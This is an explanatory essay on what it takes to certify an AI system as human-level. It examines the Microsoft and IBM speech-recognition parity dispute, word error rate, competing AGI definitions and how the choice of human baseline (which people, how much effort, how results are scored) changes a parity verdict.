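# What it should take to certify an AI system as performing at human level

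## How speech recognition was declared equal to people

A parity claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task as well as people do. Normally, the system and a stated group of people take the same test, and the developer announces that the system's score is level with the people's score (the human baseline). One of the best documented cases is automatic speech recognition, in which a computer turns recorded speech into text. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals. Five months later IBM published its own test of professionals, who made fewer errors than the ones Microsoft had tested, and concluded that machines had not yet matched people.

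Researchers had by then been working on speech recognition for some sixty years. In the 1950s, Bell Labs built a machine that could recognise spoken numbers (McGuire, 2025, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*). *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), the Microsoft paper that made the claim, traces the later history through a series of test tasks for which DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the data. Researchers began with a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar, then moved on to newspaper text read aloud, broadcast news and finally telephone conversation. Conversation is hard to recognise because people hesitate, correct themselves and pronounce words carelessly.

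### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate. They line the transcript up with a reference transcript, which they treat as correct, and count the substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), the deletions (a word left out) and the insertions (a word that nobody spoke). The formula, in the form McGuire gives it but with the length of the reference written as *N*, is

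$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions.

Suppose a caller says "we drove to the lake on Friday with my sister", which is ten words, and the machine transcribes it as "we drove to a lake Friday with my little sister". The transcript has "a" for "the" (*S* = 1), omits "on" (*D* = 1) and adds "little" (*I* = 1), so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The rate is 30% even though the machine transcribed eight of the caller's ten words correctly, because added words also count as errors. With enough added words, the rate can exceed 100%.

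This sum gives every word the same weight. Writing "a" for "the" counts as much as writing "Monday" for "Friday", though the wrong day matters more to a reader. The result also depends on scoring conventions. Under the rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, hesitations such as "uh" are optional, so leaving them out does not count as an error. Human transcribers also produce the reference transcript, and they can make mistakes.

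### Switchboard and CallHome

Apart from Baidu, the companies and laboratories in this section all used a test set of English telephone calls that NIST issued in 2000. In one half, called Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, such as sports or politics. The other half, CallHome, consists of calls between friends or family members about whatever they like.

The two halves, Switchboard and CallHome, are almost the same size. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) count 40 speakers in each, with about 21,400 words in Switchboard and 21,600 in CallHome. Switchboard lasts 2.1 hours and CallHome only 1.6, so CallHome has about a third more words per hour. Its conversations are also more casual, and sometimes several people share one end of the line. The companies would compete over tenths of a percentage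 point, each equal to about 21 words in either half.

*Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) reports that early statistical systems got more than half the words wrong in conversational speech. By the mid-2000s the error rate on Switchboard had settled at around 15%. Then developers turned to deep neural networks, which learn patterns over long stretches of sound and text, and the rate began to fall again. IBM's researchers listed successive error rates of 14%, 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8%, all within a few years.

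### The claims, 2015 to 2021

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, compared its recogniser with people on easier material. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, December 2015) reported error rates for the recogniser and for workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The recogniser had the lower error rate on three of the four English sets of speech read aloud. On two sets of newspaper text it scored 3.6% and 5.0%, where the workers scored 5.0% and 8.1%. On the clearer of two sets of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection, it scored 5.3% and the workers 5.8%. The workers did slightly better on the harder audiobooks, with 12.7% against 13.3%. In Mandarin, on a hundred short voice queries, the recogniser scored 3.7% and five people working together scored 4.0%. The Mechanical Turk workers still did better on noisy recordings and on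 most accents, and Baidu's team claimed only that a single system that beats people in most scenarios was "imminently achievable".

Microsoft turned to conversational speech ten months later. A human error rate of 4% had circulated for years, but Xiong and colleagues traced it to a "personal communication" in a 1997 article and could find no evidence for it. So they had professional transcribers work through the NIST test set. The professionals got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. In the October 2016 version of the paper, the machine's error rates were 5.9% and 11.1%. It made about a dozen fewer errors than the professionals on Switchboard, a difference too small to show in the rounded figures. Later literature generally cites slightly better figures for the machine, 5.8% and 11.0%.

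In its less technical announcement, Microsoft said its system could now recognize the words in a conversation as accurately as a person. Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist, said, "We've reached human parity." Further down, Microsoft added some sensible qualifications. Under the heading "Parity, not perfection," it pointed out that people mishear words too, and Geoffrey Zweig, who managed the research group, said work remained on handling background noise at a party or on the highway, telling several speakers apart, and recognizing voices of every age, accent and ability.

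Some of the press repeated the claim without qualification. The Next Web's *Microsoft's speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) began, "Robots are now just as good at transcribing speech as humans". SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft says its speech recognition AI is a match for any human* (2016) asked whether this was the "death knell for stenographers everywhere". Two days later, BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition 'Parity'* (2016) was more guarded, putting the key word in quotation marks and attributing the claim to the researchers. Within a day of the research paper's publication, a headline had described the system as a match for "any human", although the paper had compared one system with one vendor's transcribers on calls by 80 speakers.

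IBM's researchers thought an error rate of 5.9% was rather high for professionals and commissioned their own measurement. Their best transcriber, whose work a colleague had checked, got 5.1% of words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's newest system scored 5.5% and 10.3%, a record at the time, but Saon and colleagues declined to call it parity. They judged parity to be within reach on Switchboard, where most of the test speakers also appeared in the training data, but "a distant dream" on CallHome. In October, Microsoft's error rate of 11.0% on CallHome had been marginally better than the human baseline. Compared with IBM's new baseline of 6.8%, it meant about 60% more errors than a person made.

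In August 2017 Microsoft reported a new system that matched IBM's human error rate on Switchboard, 5.1%. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) did not contest IBM's lower human figure. They concluded that human performance "falls within a range depending on the level of effort expended", and described their system as on a par with the human measurement that had taken more effort. They tested it only on the Switchboard half and left CallHome, where IBM had found a much wider gap, to future work. In its public announcement, Microsoft this time acknowledged IBM's study and listed distant microphones, noisy rooms, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

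The next claim went beyond parity. In October 2020, Nguyen and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany reported "super-human performance" on Switchboard, with an error rate of 5.0% from a system that could transcribe live, less than two seconds behind the speaker. Their human baseline was 5.5%, the average of Microsoft's 5.9% and IBM's 5.1%. The margin depends on that choice, since 5.0% is half a point below the average but only 0.1 points, or about twenty words, below IBM's figure. They did not extend the claim to CallHome, where their system's error rate was 10.1%, well above the 6.8% that IBM had measured for people.

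IBM closed that gap itself in 2021, when Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury combined several recognisers in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*. They reached error rates of 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, where the system exactly matched IBM's own best transcriber. If any result justified the 2016 announcement, it was this one, but the three researchers were cautious about it. They attributed the system's lead on Switchboard partly to speakers who also appeared in its training data and to settings tuned on the test itself, and they acknowledged that the human error rate might be an overestimate. On two other sets of telephone calls, from 2002 and 2004, the system remained slightly behind people, at 6.3% against 6.0% and 5.2% against 4.7%.

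Word error rates on the NIST test set, with the human baseline that each team used:

| Date | Developer | Switchboard: machine | Switchboard: people | CallHome: machine | CallHome: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | 5.1% (IBM's figure) | no result | – |
| October 2020 | Karlsruhe | 5.0% | 5.5% (average of two studies) | 10.1% | no comparison |
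| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

### What the companies disagreed about

Speech recognition really did improve. On Switchboard, the error rate fell from about 15% to about 5% in little more than a decade. Developers had used that test since 2000, and in 2017 IBM worried that they had merely learned its quirks. It therefore also reported results on older sets of calls that had lain unused for more than ten years. Its system had an error rate of 8.3% on the 2002 set, and by 2021 its successor had reduced that to 6.3%. Repeated practice on a single test would not have produced this improvement, because the developers had tuned their settings on the 2000 test and not on the 2002 set.

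The two companies' systems also performed similarly. Microsoft's 2016 system and IBM's 2017 system were 0.3 points apart on Switchboard and 0.7 on CallHome. Their measurements of human performance differed more, by 0.8 points on Switchboard and 4.5 on CallHome, although both companies had hired professionals to transcribe the same recordings. Whether a machine had matched people in those months depended less on the machine than on which company's transcribers one used as the benchmark and which half of the test one looked at.

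### Accuracy in 2026

On clean recordings of a single speaker, the best systems now make far fewer errors than people did in earlier tests. The gains listed in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recogniser from the Chinese company Alibaba, imply error rates of about 1.2% and 2.2% on the two LibriSpeech audiobook sets. Baidu's crowd workers had error rates of 5.8% and 12.7% on the same sets in 2015. Short English clips no longer separate good systems very well, so researchers have widened the tests. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public ranking of 86 systems on 12 datasets, which include long recordings and languages other than English. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) gives the saturation of the short English tests as one reason the ranking exists.

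*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested seven current recognisers, including commercial products from OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Deepgram, on recordings with several speakers. Their word error rates were between 30% and 39% even in the clean condition, and the highest rate with added noise was 50%. For six of the seven, more than two thirds of the errors in the clean condition were deletions, meaning that the recogniser left words out rather than misheard them. People also find crowded conversation hard to follow, so these rates alone do not show that the recognisers do worse than humans. They do show that an error rate of 1% or 2% on audiobooks is a poor guide for a buyer who wants minutes of a meeting.

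A low overall error rate can also hide errors in the words that matter most, because the formula weights every word equally. In *KeyASRBench*, Wei and Zhao (2026) tested seven systems on Chinese and English clips and separately counted errors in names, products and technical terms. Overall error rates ran from 5.3% to 12.9%, while rates on these key terms ran from 13.6% to 33.8%. The clips had been chosen partly on the basis of models' results, which could have inflated the key-term rates, so Wei and Zhao added half an hour of speech chosen without reference to any model. The systems still got between 10.7% and 27.3% of the key terms wrong in that speech.

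Researchers still publish direct comparisons with people, and not all of them favour the machine. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared automatic transcripts of US radio with human ones on 600 clips, mostly of clear and planned speech, and found a word error rate of 5.14%. A second person independently transcribed 100 of the clips, and the two human transcripts differed by 2.57%, half as much. The pipeline was meant to process a large archive rather than set a record, and stronger recognisers might narrow the difference. The researchers called the gap "modest" and took it to mean that the machine was approaching the level at which people agree with each other.

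## What the claim of human-level performance says

IBM's 2017 speech recogniser made fewer errors on Switchboard than Microsoft's professional transcribers but more than IBM's best transcriber, so whether it reached human level depends on which transcribers it is compared with. Readers learn very little from a claim of "human level" performance unless they are also told which people the system matches and on how much of their work.

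### Which people, and how much of their work

The weakest claim of human-level performance is that a machine matches the average adult. That standard is reasonable for recognising a dog in a photograph but useless for translating Mandarin contracts, which most adults cannot do. An employer would more likely compare the machine with the median professional. In chess and Go, the standard was the best expert, since the public waited for a machine to beat the world champion. A fourth standard is the working process, in which people work in teams and check each other. IBM came close to this standard when a colleague checked its best transcriber's work, as did Baidu when five people answered its Mandarin voice queries together. Publishers and courts seldom rely on one unchecked person, so a machine that equals a lone professional may still do worse than the process it would replace.

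Claims of human-level performance vary just as widely in how much work they cover. A machine can match people on one test (the Switchboard calls), on a task (transcribing telephone calls), on a job (a court stenographer's, which includes asking a mumbling witness to repeat an answer) or across all thinking. Four standards and four amounts of work make sixteen different claims, and evidence for one is seldom enough for the next. The 2016 headline that called Microsoft's system a match for "any human" took a result about some professionals on one test and presented it as a claim about the best expert and the whole task.

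### As good as people, or hard to tell from them

A system is human-level at a task if it does the task as well as people do, and human-like if observers cannot tell its answers from a person's. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known test of machine intelligence, the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, tests for likeness. In it, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

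Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, measured likeness separately from quality. For their study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October, they collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three involved language (captioning images, associating words, conversation) and three vision (naming an image's main colour, listing objects, moving the eyes across a scene). In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges decided whether an answer came from a person or a machine. The researchers summed up the judgments in a detectability score:

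$$D = \frac{p(H \mid H) + p(M \mid M)}{2}$$

Here *p(H|H)* is the share of human answers that judges labelled human, and *p(M|M)* is the share of machine answers they labelled machine. A machine that judges always tell apart from humans scores 1, and one they can only guess about scores 0.5. For image captions the two shares were 67% and 46%, which gives a score of about 0.57. Conversations also scored 0.57, and word associations scored 0.53. GPT-4o, a single OpenAI model that Zhang and colleagues tested on all six tasks, scored between 0.44 and 0.56.

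These figures do not mean that the machines did the tasks well. One captioning program, GIT, beat another, BLIP, on a standard measure of caption quality, yet judges found BLIP's captions harder to tell from a person's. The researchers give the example of a half-hidden dog that both a person and a machine take for a wolf. Both are wrong, and the machine has imitated the person perfectly. A machine can also give itself away by being too good. When judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 live, through a phone app, they picked out the machine every time, and the researchers suggest that its ease with technical chemistry and physics was one of the clues. (Judges did make mistakes against a later model, Llama 3, with its safeguards switched off.)

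Likeness also depends on who is judging. A simple statistical classifier trained on human and machine captions reached a detectability of about 0.78, compared with 0.57 for people. Many of the 37 systems are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 imitate people. But the finding that likeness and quality are separate does not depend on the models' age, and other researchers had already found the same in vision. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, the best models were more accurate than people on most sets of distorted images but still made different mistakes. A reviewer who has spent years catching human mistakes may therefore not be looking for the ones a machine makes.

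### Three definitions of human-level thinking

Claims that an AI system matches humans at all kinds of thinking are usually described as claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers have proposed several definitions of AGI that are precise enough to test, and three of them show how much it matters which people the system is compared with and on which tasks.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind grade a system's performance and classify it as narrow or general. "Emerging" performance is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as Superhuman but narrow.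 They rate the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only Emerging, because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, so the scale compares a system's English writing with that of people literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard much harder to meet, because a system could translate contracts better than 99% of all adults and still fall below the median translator.

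Morris and colleagues criticise an older definition, "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do", for not specifying which tasks or which people. Their own scheme largely specifies the people but does not list the tasks. They also decline to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI systems that act on their own, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the scheme's two grades of generality are too few and propose five.

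*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a different person, the "well-educated adult", and lists the tasks. The tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of intelligence testing. Ten domains, from mathematics and general knowledge to memory and speed, each count for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain something newly learned. Speech recognition, the subject of the dispute between Microsoft and IBM, is worth four of the 100 points, and GPT-5 earned all four.

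The score adds up marks for abilities. It is not a percentile, because nobody gave the full battery to a sample of well-educated adults. Many of them would presumably fall short of 100%, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. They also exclude specialised professional know-how, so a perfect score would not mean that the system could do people's jobs. They warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well.

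In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed measuring people as well. Its paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty.

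Burnell and colleagues distinguish three possible results. A system that scores below the median on even one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want further scrutiny because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, since a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure and a model may give very different answers when asked the same question twice.

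If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but most of the people whose scores set the medians would still fail to beat all ten.

The framework included no results for any real system. Good tests were scarce for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of these abilities.

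### One system, three verdicts

A hypothetical system writes, calculates, reasons and converses very well but retains nothing it has learned from one day to the next. Testers give it 100 cognitive tasks, and it reaches the median of skilled adults on 92. Five of the eight tasks it fails depend on remembering the day before. The other three are specialist work, such as translating contracts, at which it does better than only 40% of professional translators.

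| Definition | People it is compared with | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults skilled at each task | At least the median on 92 of 100 tasks | Competent AGI, if 90% of tasks is enough |
| AGI score | A well-educated adult | Full marks in nine domains, none for memory storage: 90% | Not yet AGI |
| Cognitive profile | Adults with upper secondary education | Above the median on nine faculties, 20th percentile on memory | Significant weaknesses |

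Depending on the definition, the same system is an AGI, most of an AGI, or a system with a serious defect. Small choices within a definition can also change the verdict. If the Levels required 95% of tasks, the system would drop to Emerging, and if the testers made learning compulsory, it could fail at any percentage. The cognitive profile counts knowledge of facts as part of memory, so a tester who gave facts more weight might lift the system above the median and hide its amnesia. The contract translations count against the system only in the Levels, because the AGI score leaves out specialist skills and the cognitive profile compares the system with ordinary adults, hardly any of whom could translate a contract. A developer who chose the definition after seeing these results could therefore announce whichever verdict it preferred.

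### Objections to the term itself

Some critics object to the phrase whichever people and tasks are chosen. Poibeau (2022) argues in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation* that it misdescribes what translators do. "Superhuman" makes sense for Go, which has simple rules and a clear winner, but a translation has no single right answer. Translators choose words to suit the reader and the occasion, and they rephrase where a literal version would be clumsy. The contests that produced the parity claims, however, mostly scored translations of short, plainly written news stories.

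His best example is the French edition of the textbook *Deep Learning*. People spent about three months preparing for the machine translation, which included marking passages that the program should leave alone and compiling a dictionary of 200 technical terms. Revision took another ten weeks. News reports said that a computer had translated in twelve hours what would have taken people weeks, but they were comparing a human translator with a team of people using a program.

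Part of Poibeau's case is out of date. He was writing about systems that mostly worked one sentence at a time, and he thought they couldn't relate a text to the real world. Current language models process whole documents and draw on a great deal of information about the world. His objection to the word "parity" holds up better, because the word turns a score on one product of a job into a statement about the people who do the job. That is a reason to state the claim narrowly, but not to stop comparing systems with people.

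Seven researchers, writing in *Science* in August 2026, reject the idea that AI advances along a single scale towards human level and beyond, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. They would instead ask whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. That is a better question for most buyers, but where people already fill the role, the buyer will still want to know whether the system does it as well as they do.

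### The claim as an argument

A parity claim starts from two scores on a test and ends with a statement about work in the world. Five premises have to carry it from one to the other:

1. The human baseline fairly represents the people whom the claim names.
2. The reference answers are good enough to score both sides.
3. The scores are close enough to count as equal, and so are the numbers of errors that matter.
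4. The test covers the task.
5. The result holds in the conditions of use.

If all five are true, the system does the task as well as those people do, in the setting where someone intends to use it. Any one of them can be false while the other four are true, and then the conclusion does not follow.

On the CallHome recordings, Microsoft's 2016 system was level with the professionals Microsoft had tested but far behind IBM's best transcriber. A claim of human-level performance needs a fair baseline, because a different choice of transcribers can make "as accurate as professionals" doubtful even when the system, recordings and scoring stay the same.

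Errors in a test's answer key can give unequal performers the same score. If the key to a 100-question test is wrong on ten questions, an expert who answers every question correctly scores 90. A machine that learned from the same people who wrote the key might get eight of the 90 correctly keyed questions wrong but repeat the key's mistake on eight of the other ten. It would also score 90, although at most 84 of its answers would actually be correct.

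The same number of errors can also do different amounts of harm. Suppose that a secretary and a machine each get 50 words wrong in a thousand words of a doctor's dictation. The secretary's errors are all dropped articles and misheard fillers, while five of the machine's are wrong drug names. Their word error rates are identical, but the machine's errors could do patients more harm.

A test may cover only part of the task named in a claim, as happened in machine translation. The organisers of a 2019 translation competition announced "super-human" performance for one system on English-to-German news. In a side test at the same event, on English-to-Czech legal agreements, they found that even very good systems produced "practically useless" translations because they did not keep the terms of an agreement consistent. That finding is compatible with a claim of super-human performance on news,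 but not on translation in general.

A system's rating can depend on the conditions of use. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because it drew better than most people can. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users did not know how to word requests to get its best work.

The claim needs all five premises, so strong evidence for four of them cannot make up for the lack of the fifth. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only 59% sure that all five hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If a premise is false, the scores are no longer a reason to believe that the machine is as good as people, though it may still be as good, or better, for reasons the test did not capture. A developer can always make a narrower claim that needs less support. The claim "our system and these transcribers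 made about the same number of errors on these 80 speakers" hardly depends on the premises about coverage and conditions of use, and it would have been true in October 2016.

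## Which people set the standard, and under what conditions

Microsoft and IBM measured human error rates of 11.3% and 6.8%, respectively, on the same CallHome recordings. Both companies used NIST's scoring tools, and neither was careless, but they tested different people under different conditions. The first premise of a parity claim is that the human baseline fairly represents the people named in the claim, and whether it does depends on how those people were tested.

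### How Microsoft and IBM tested their transcribers

Microsoft wanted to know how well professionals transcribe on an ordinary working day. A large commercial vendor already transcribed dozens of hours of audio for Microsoft every week, in two passes. One person typed out each recording from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected mistakes. One week, Xiong and colleagues added the NIST recordings to the vendor's list "without further comment". The transcribers received the audio as the machine did, cut into short sentences or fragments from one side of the call. Separating the speakers helped the transcribers, but it also meant they could not hear what the other person had just said.

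IBM wanted to know how well professionals could transcribe the test calls. Its contractor, Appen, knew about the experiment, and three of its staff are co-authors of the paper. Appen chose four native speakers of American English for the quality of their past work and introduced them to the guidelines behind the reference transcripts, which cover details such as contractions and half-spoken words. Three of them transcribed the calls independently, listening three or four times and spending 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio. At that pace, the test's 3.7 hours of recordings took each person 44 to 52 hours. The fourth, a senior transcriber, then checked all three transcripts, spending nearly two minutes on each minute of audio.

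Saon and colleagues published every transcriber's word error rate before and after this check. The averages in the table are calculated from their figures.

| | Switchboard: unchecked | Switchboard: checked | CallHome: unchecked | CallHome: checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, transcriber 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| IBM, transcriber 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| IBM, transcriber 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
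| IBM, average | 5.7% | 5.3% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| Microsoft's vendor | – | 5.9% | – | 11.3% |

IBM used transcriber 2's checked work as its human baseline. Transcriber 2 had the lowest error rate in all four columns, which was probably not just luck. Even so, the result on Switchboard depended on which transcriber IBM used. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5% there, better than transcriber 1's checked work but worse than the checked average. IBM could have announced parity on Switchboard if it had hired only transcriber 1. On CallHome, the system's 10.3% error rate was worse than every human figure IBM obtained, checked or unchecked.

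Reporting the best transcriber instead of the average explains only 0.6 of the 4.5 points between IBM's and Microsoft's CallHome figures. The other 3.9 points could come from the selection of transcribers, the guidelines, the extra time or the way the audio was presented. The two experiments differed in all these respects, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Saon and colleagues noticed that Microsoft's transcribers left out far more words on CallHome than IBM's best transcriber did. The ten words Microsoft's transcribers omitted most often account for 444 errors, compared with 135 for the IBM transcriber's own top ten. That difference is worth about 1.4 points, nearly a third of the gap between their error rates. Most of these words were very short. Microsoft's transcribers dropped "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times, and murmurs like "uh-huh" 41 times. A person typing up a call for a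 client might reasonably skip a stray "uh-huh", but the scoring counts it as an error. Some of IBM's advantage may therefore have come from its transcriber knowing what the scorers wanted rather than hearing the callers better.

Two of the Microsoft researchers, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), offered another explanation in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They report that IBM's team told them its transcribers could hear the entire conversation. That would help a good deal on a call between relatives, because a name that is unintelligible the first time may be clear the third time, and the listener gets used to how the caller speaks. Giving people isolated fragments put them in the same position as Microsoft's machine, which did not use such context, but it also took away an advantage that people normally have.

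However, Stolcke and Droppo say that the Microsoft team also adjusted the spelling and format of the human transcripts by trial and error until they fitted the answer key. They admit that this was effectively "cheating" in the humans' favour.

### Where to stop

Stolcke and Droppo agreed that IBM had probed the limits of human accuracy much more thoroughly, but pointed out that it could have gone further by hiring more transcribers or letting them discuss the passages they disagreed on. Someone has to decide "where to draw the line on human effort", because the recordings alone don't determine it.

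Effort makes a large difference. In a Linguistic Data Consortium study cited by Stolcke and Droppo, very careful independent transcripts of a later set of telephone calls differed from each other by 4.1% to 4.5%, and quick ones by 9.6%. However, the gains seem to shrink as the work gets better. The senior transcriber's check cut transcriber 1's error rate on CallHome by 0.9 points but transcriber 2's by only 0.1. More effort would probably have lowered IBM's 6.8% somewhat, but a second drop of 4.5 points seems very unlikely. Some of the speech is ambiguous. If transcribers agree on a rule for writing down mumbles, their transcripts will match more closely even though nobody understands the mumbles any better.

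The only source for the older 4% estimate of human error is a "personal communication", yet it was part of the reason IBM's team doubted Microsoft's measurement. They expected their own measurement of human error on Switchboard to be close to 4%, but their best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1%.

The 4% may still have been a decent estimate, since it is close to the 4.1% to 4.5% that the consortium found for very careful transcription. But nobody knows who the transcribers were, what they listened to or how long they took. IBM's 2021 system had an error rate of 4.3% on Switchboard, which is slightly worse than people by the 4% figure but comfortably better by IBM's own measurement of human error, which does come with a description of the transcribers.

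### Choices that move a baseline

Anyone who measures human performance must decide whom to recruit, how to train and pay them, how long they may take, and what tools and context they get. They must also decide whether to report one person's result, the average, the majority vote or the best result. Researchers face these choices whether they are timing programmers on software tasks or asking biologists to set the standard for dangerous knowledge.

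Training made a large difference to human scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image recognition systems. For each picture, the test-taker may guess five categories out of a thousand, some of them obscure. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports results for five untrained people, mostly friends of the researchers. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The usual human baseline, an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 pictures, comes from one person who had first learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images.

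Machines overtook people on ImageNet in either 2012 or 2015, depending on whether the people had practised. A machine with an error rate of 15.3% beat unpractised people in 2012, and another with an error rate of 4.5% beat the better of two trained annotators in 2015. The later date is therefore based on one person. AI Impacts adds that few people practise ImageNet, so nobody knows how well a talented and highly trained person would do.

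A baseline can also be uncertain because it comes from only a few people. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions, meant to require only a high-school education. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from nine participants. The project has struck out a statement on its website that people outperformed every tested model, including the best, Claude Fable, which had scored 81.9%. If the baseline is an average, one participant scoring about 16 points lower would have erased the 1.8-point lead. The representative sample of adults that Google DeepMind has proposed would give a more reliable baseline, at least for claims about adults in general.

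Pay and procedure vary widely even within a single benchmark. SuperGLUE is a collection of ten English comprehension tests, and by 2023 machines had outscored the human baseline on six of them. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked up how researchers had obtained each baseline. Five of the ten tests are below, each with the best score among the five top-ranked systems.

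| Test | Human answers | Pay per hour | Score reported | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 5 workers, 100 questions | $23.75 | Majority vote | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 5 workers, 500 items | $17 | Majority vote | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | 4 native speakers, 166 items | Not stated | Majority vote | 81.8 | 89.6 |
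| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 2,257 online workers | $3.60 | Not stated | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| WiC (meaning of a word in context) | Annotators, 300 items | Not stated | Average | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Declerck and colleagues suspect that people did worse because their pay was low. The machines' two largest leads were on MultiRC, where the pay is unknown, and ReCoRD, where it was $3.60 an hour. But people also scored below the machines on three of the six tests where the pay was $23.75, so low pay can't fully explain the results.

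The small human samples raise another doubt. On each of those six tests, people answered only 100 questions, while the systems answered the full test. On BoolQ, that was about 3% of the test. The machine's lead of 3.4 points there amounts to three or four questions in the human sample, and people might have answered that many more correctly in a different sample of 100.

The scoring method can matter as much as the people. Suppose five workers each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time, because it fails only when at least three workers are wrong. Real people tend to miss the same hard questions, so voting improves their score by less. Even so, the 80% for WiC, where the researchers averaged individual scores, is not directly comparable to the 89% for BoolQ, where they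 took the majority vote of five workers. SuperGLUE lists both in the same row as the human baseline.

In the first version of SQuAD, a test in which people highlight the part of a paragraph that answers a question, the researchers scored one worker's answers as the human attempt and used the other workers' answers as the key. They paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to answer five questions in two minutes. A worker who highlighted "October 2016" when the others had highlighted "in October 2016" could lose the point for an exact match. Declerck and colleagues think this method probably underestimated people. The best system beat the human score on exact matches by 8.3 points on the first version and by 4.1 on the second, which used a majority vote and gave workers a minute per question. The second version also added questions with no answer, so the change of method may not explain the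 smaller lead.

### Doctors with and without textbooks

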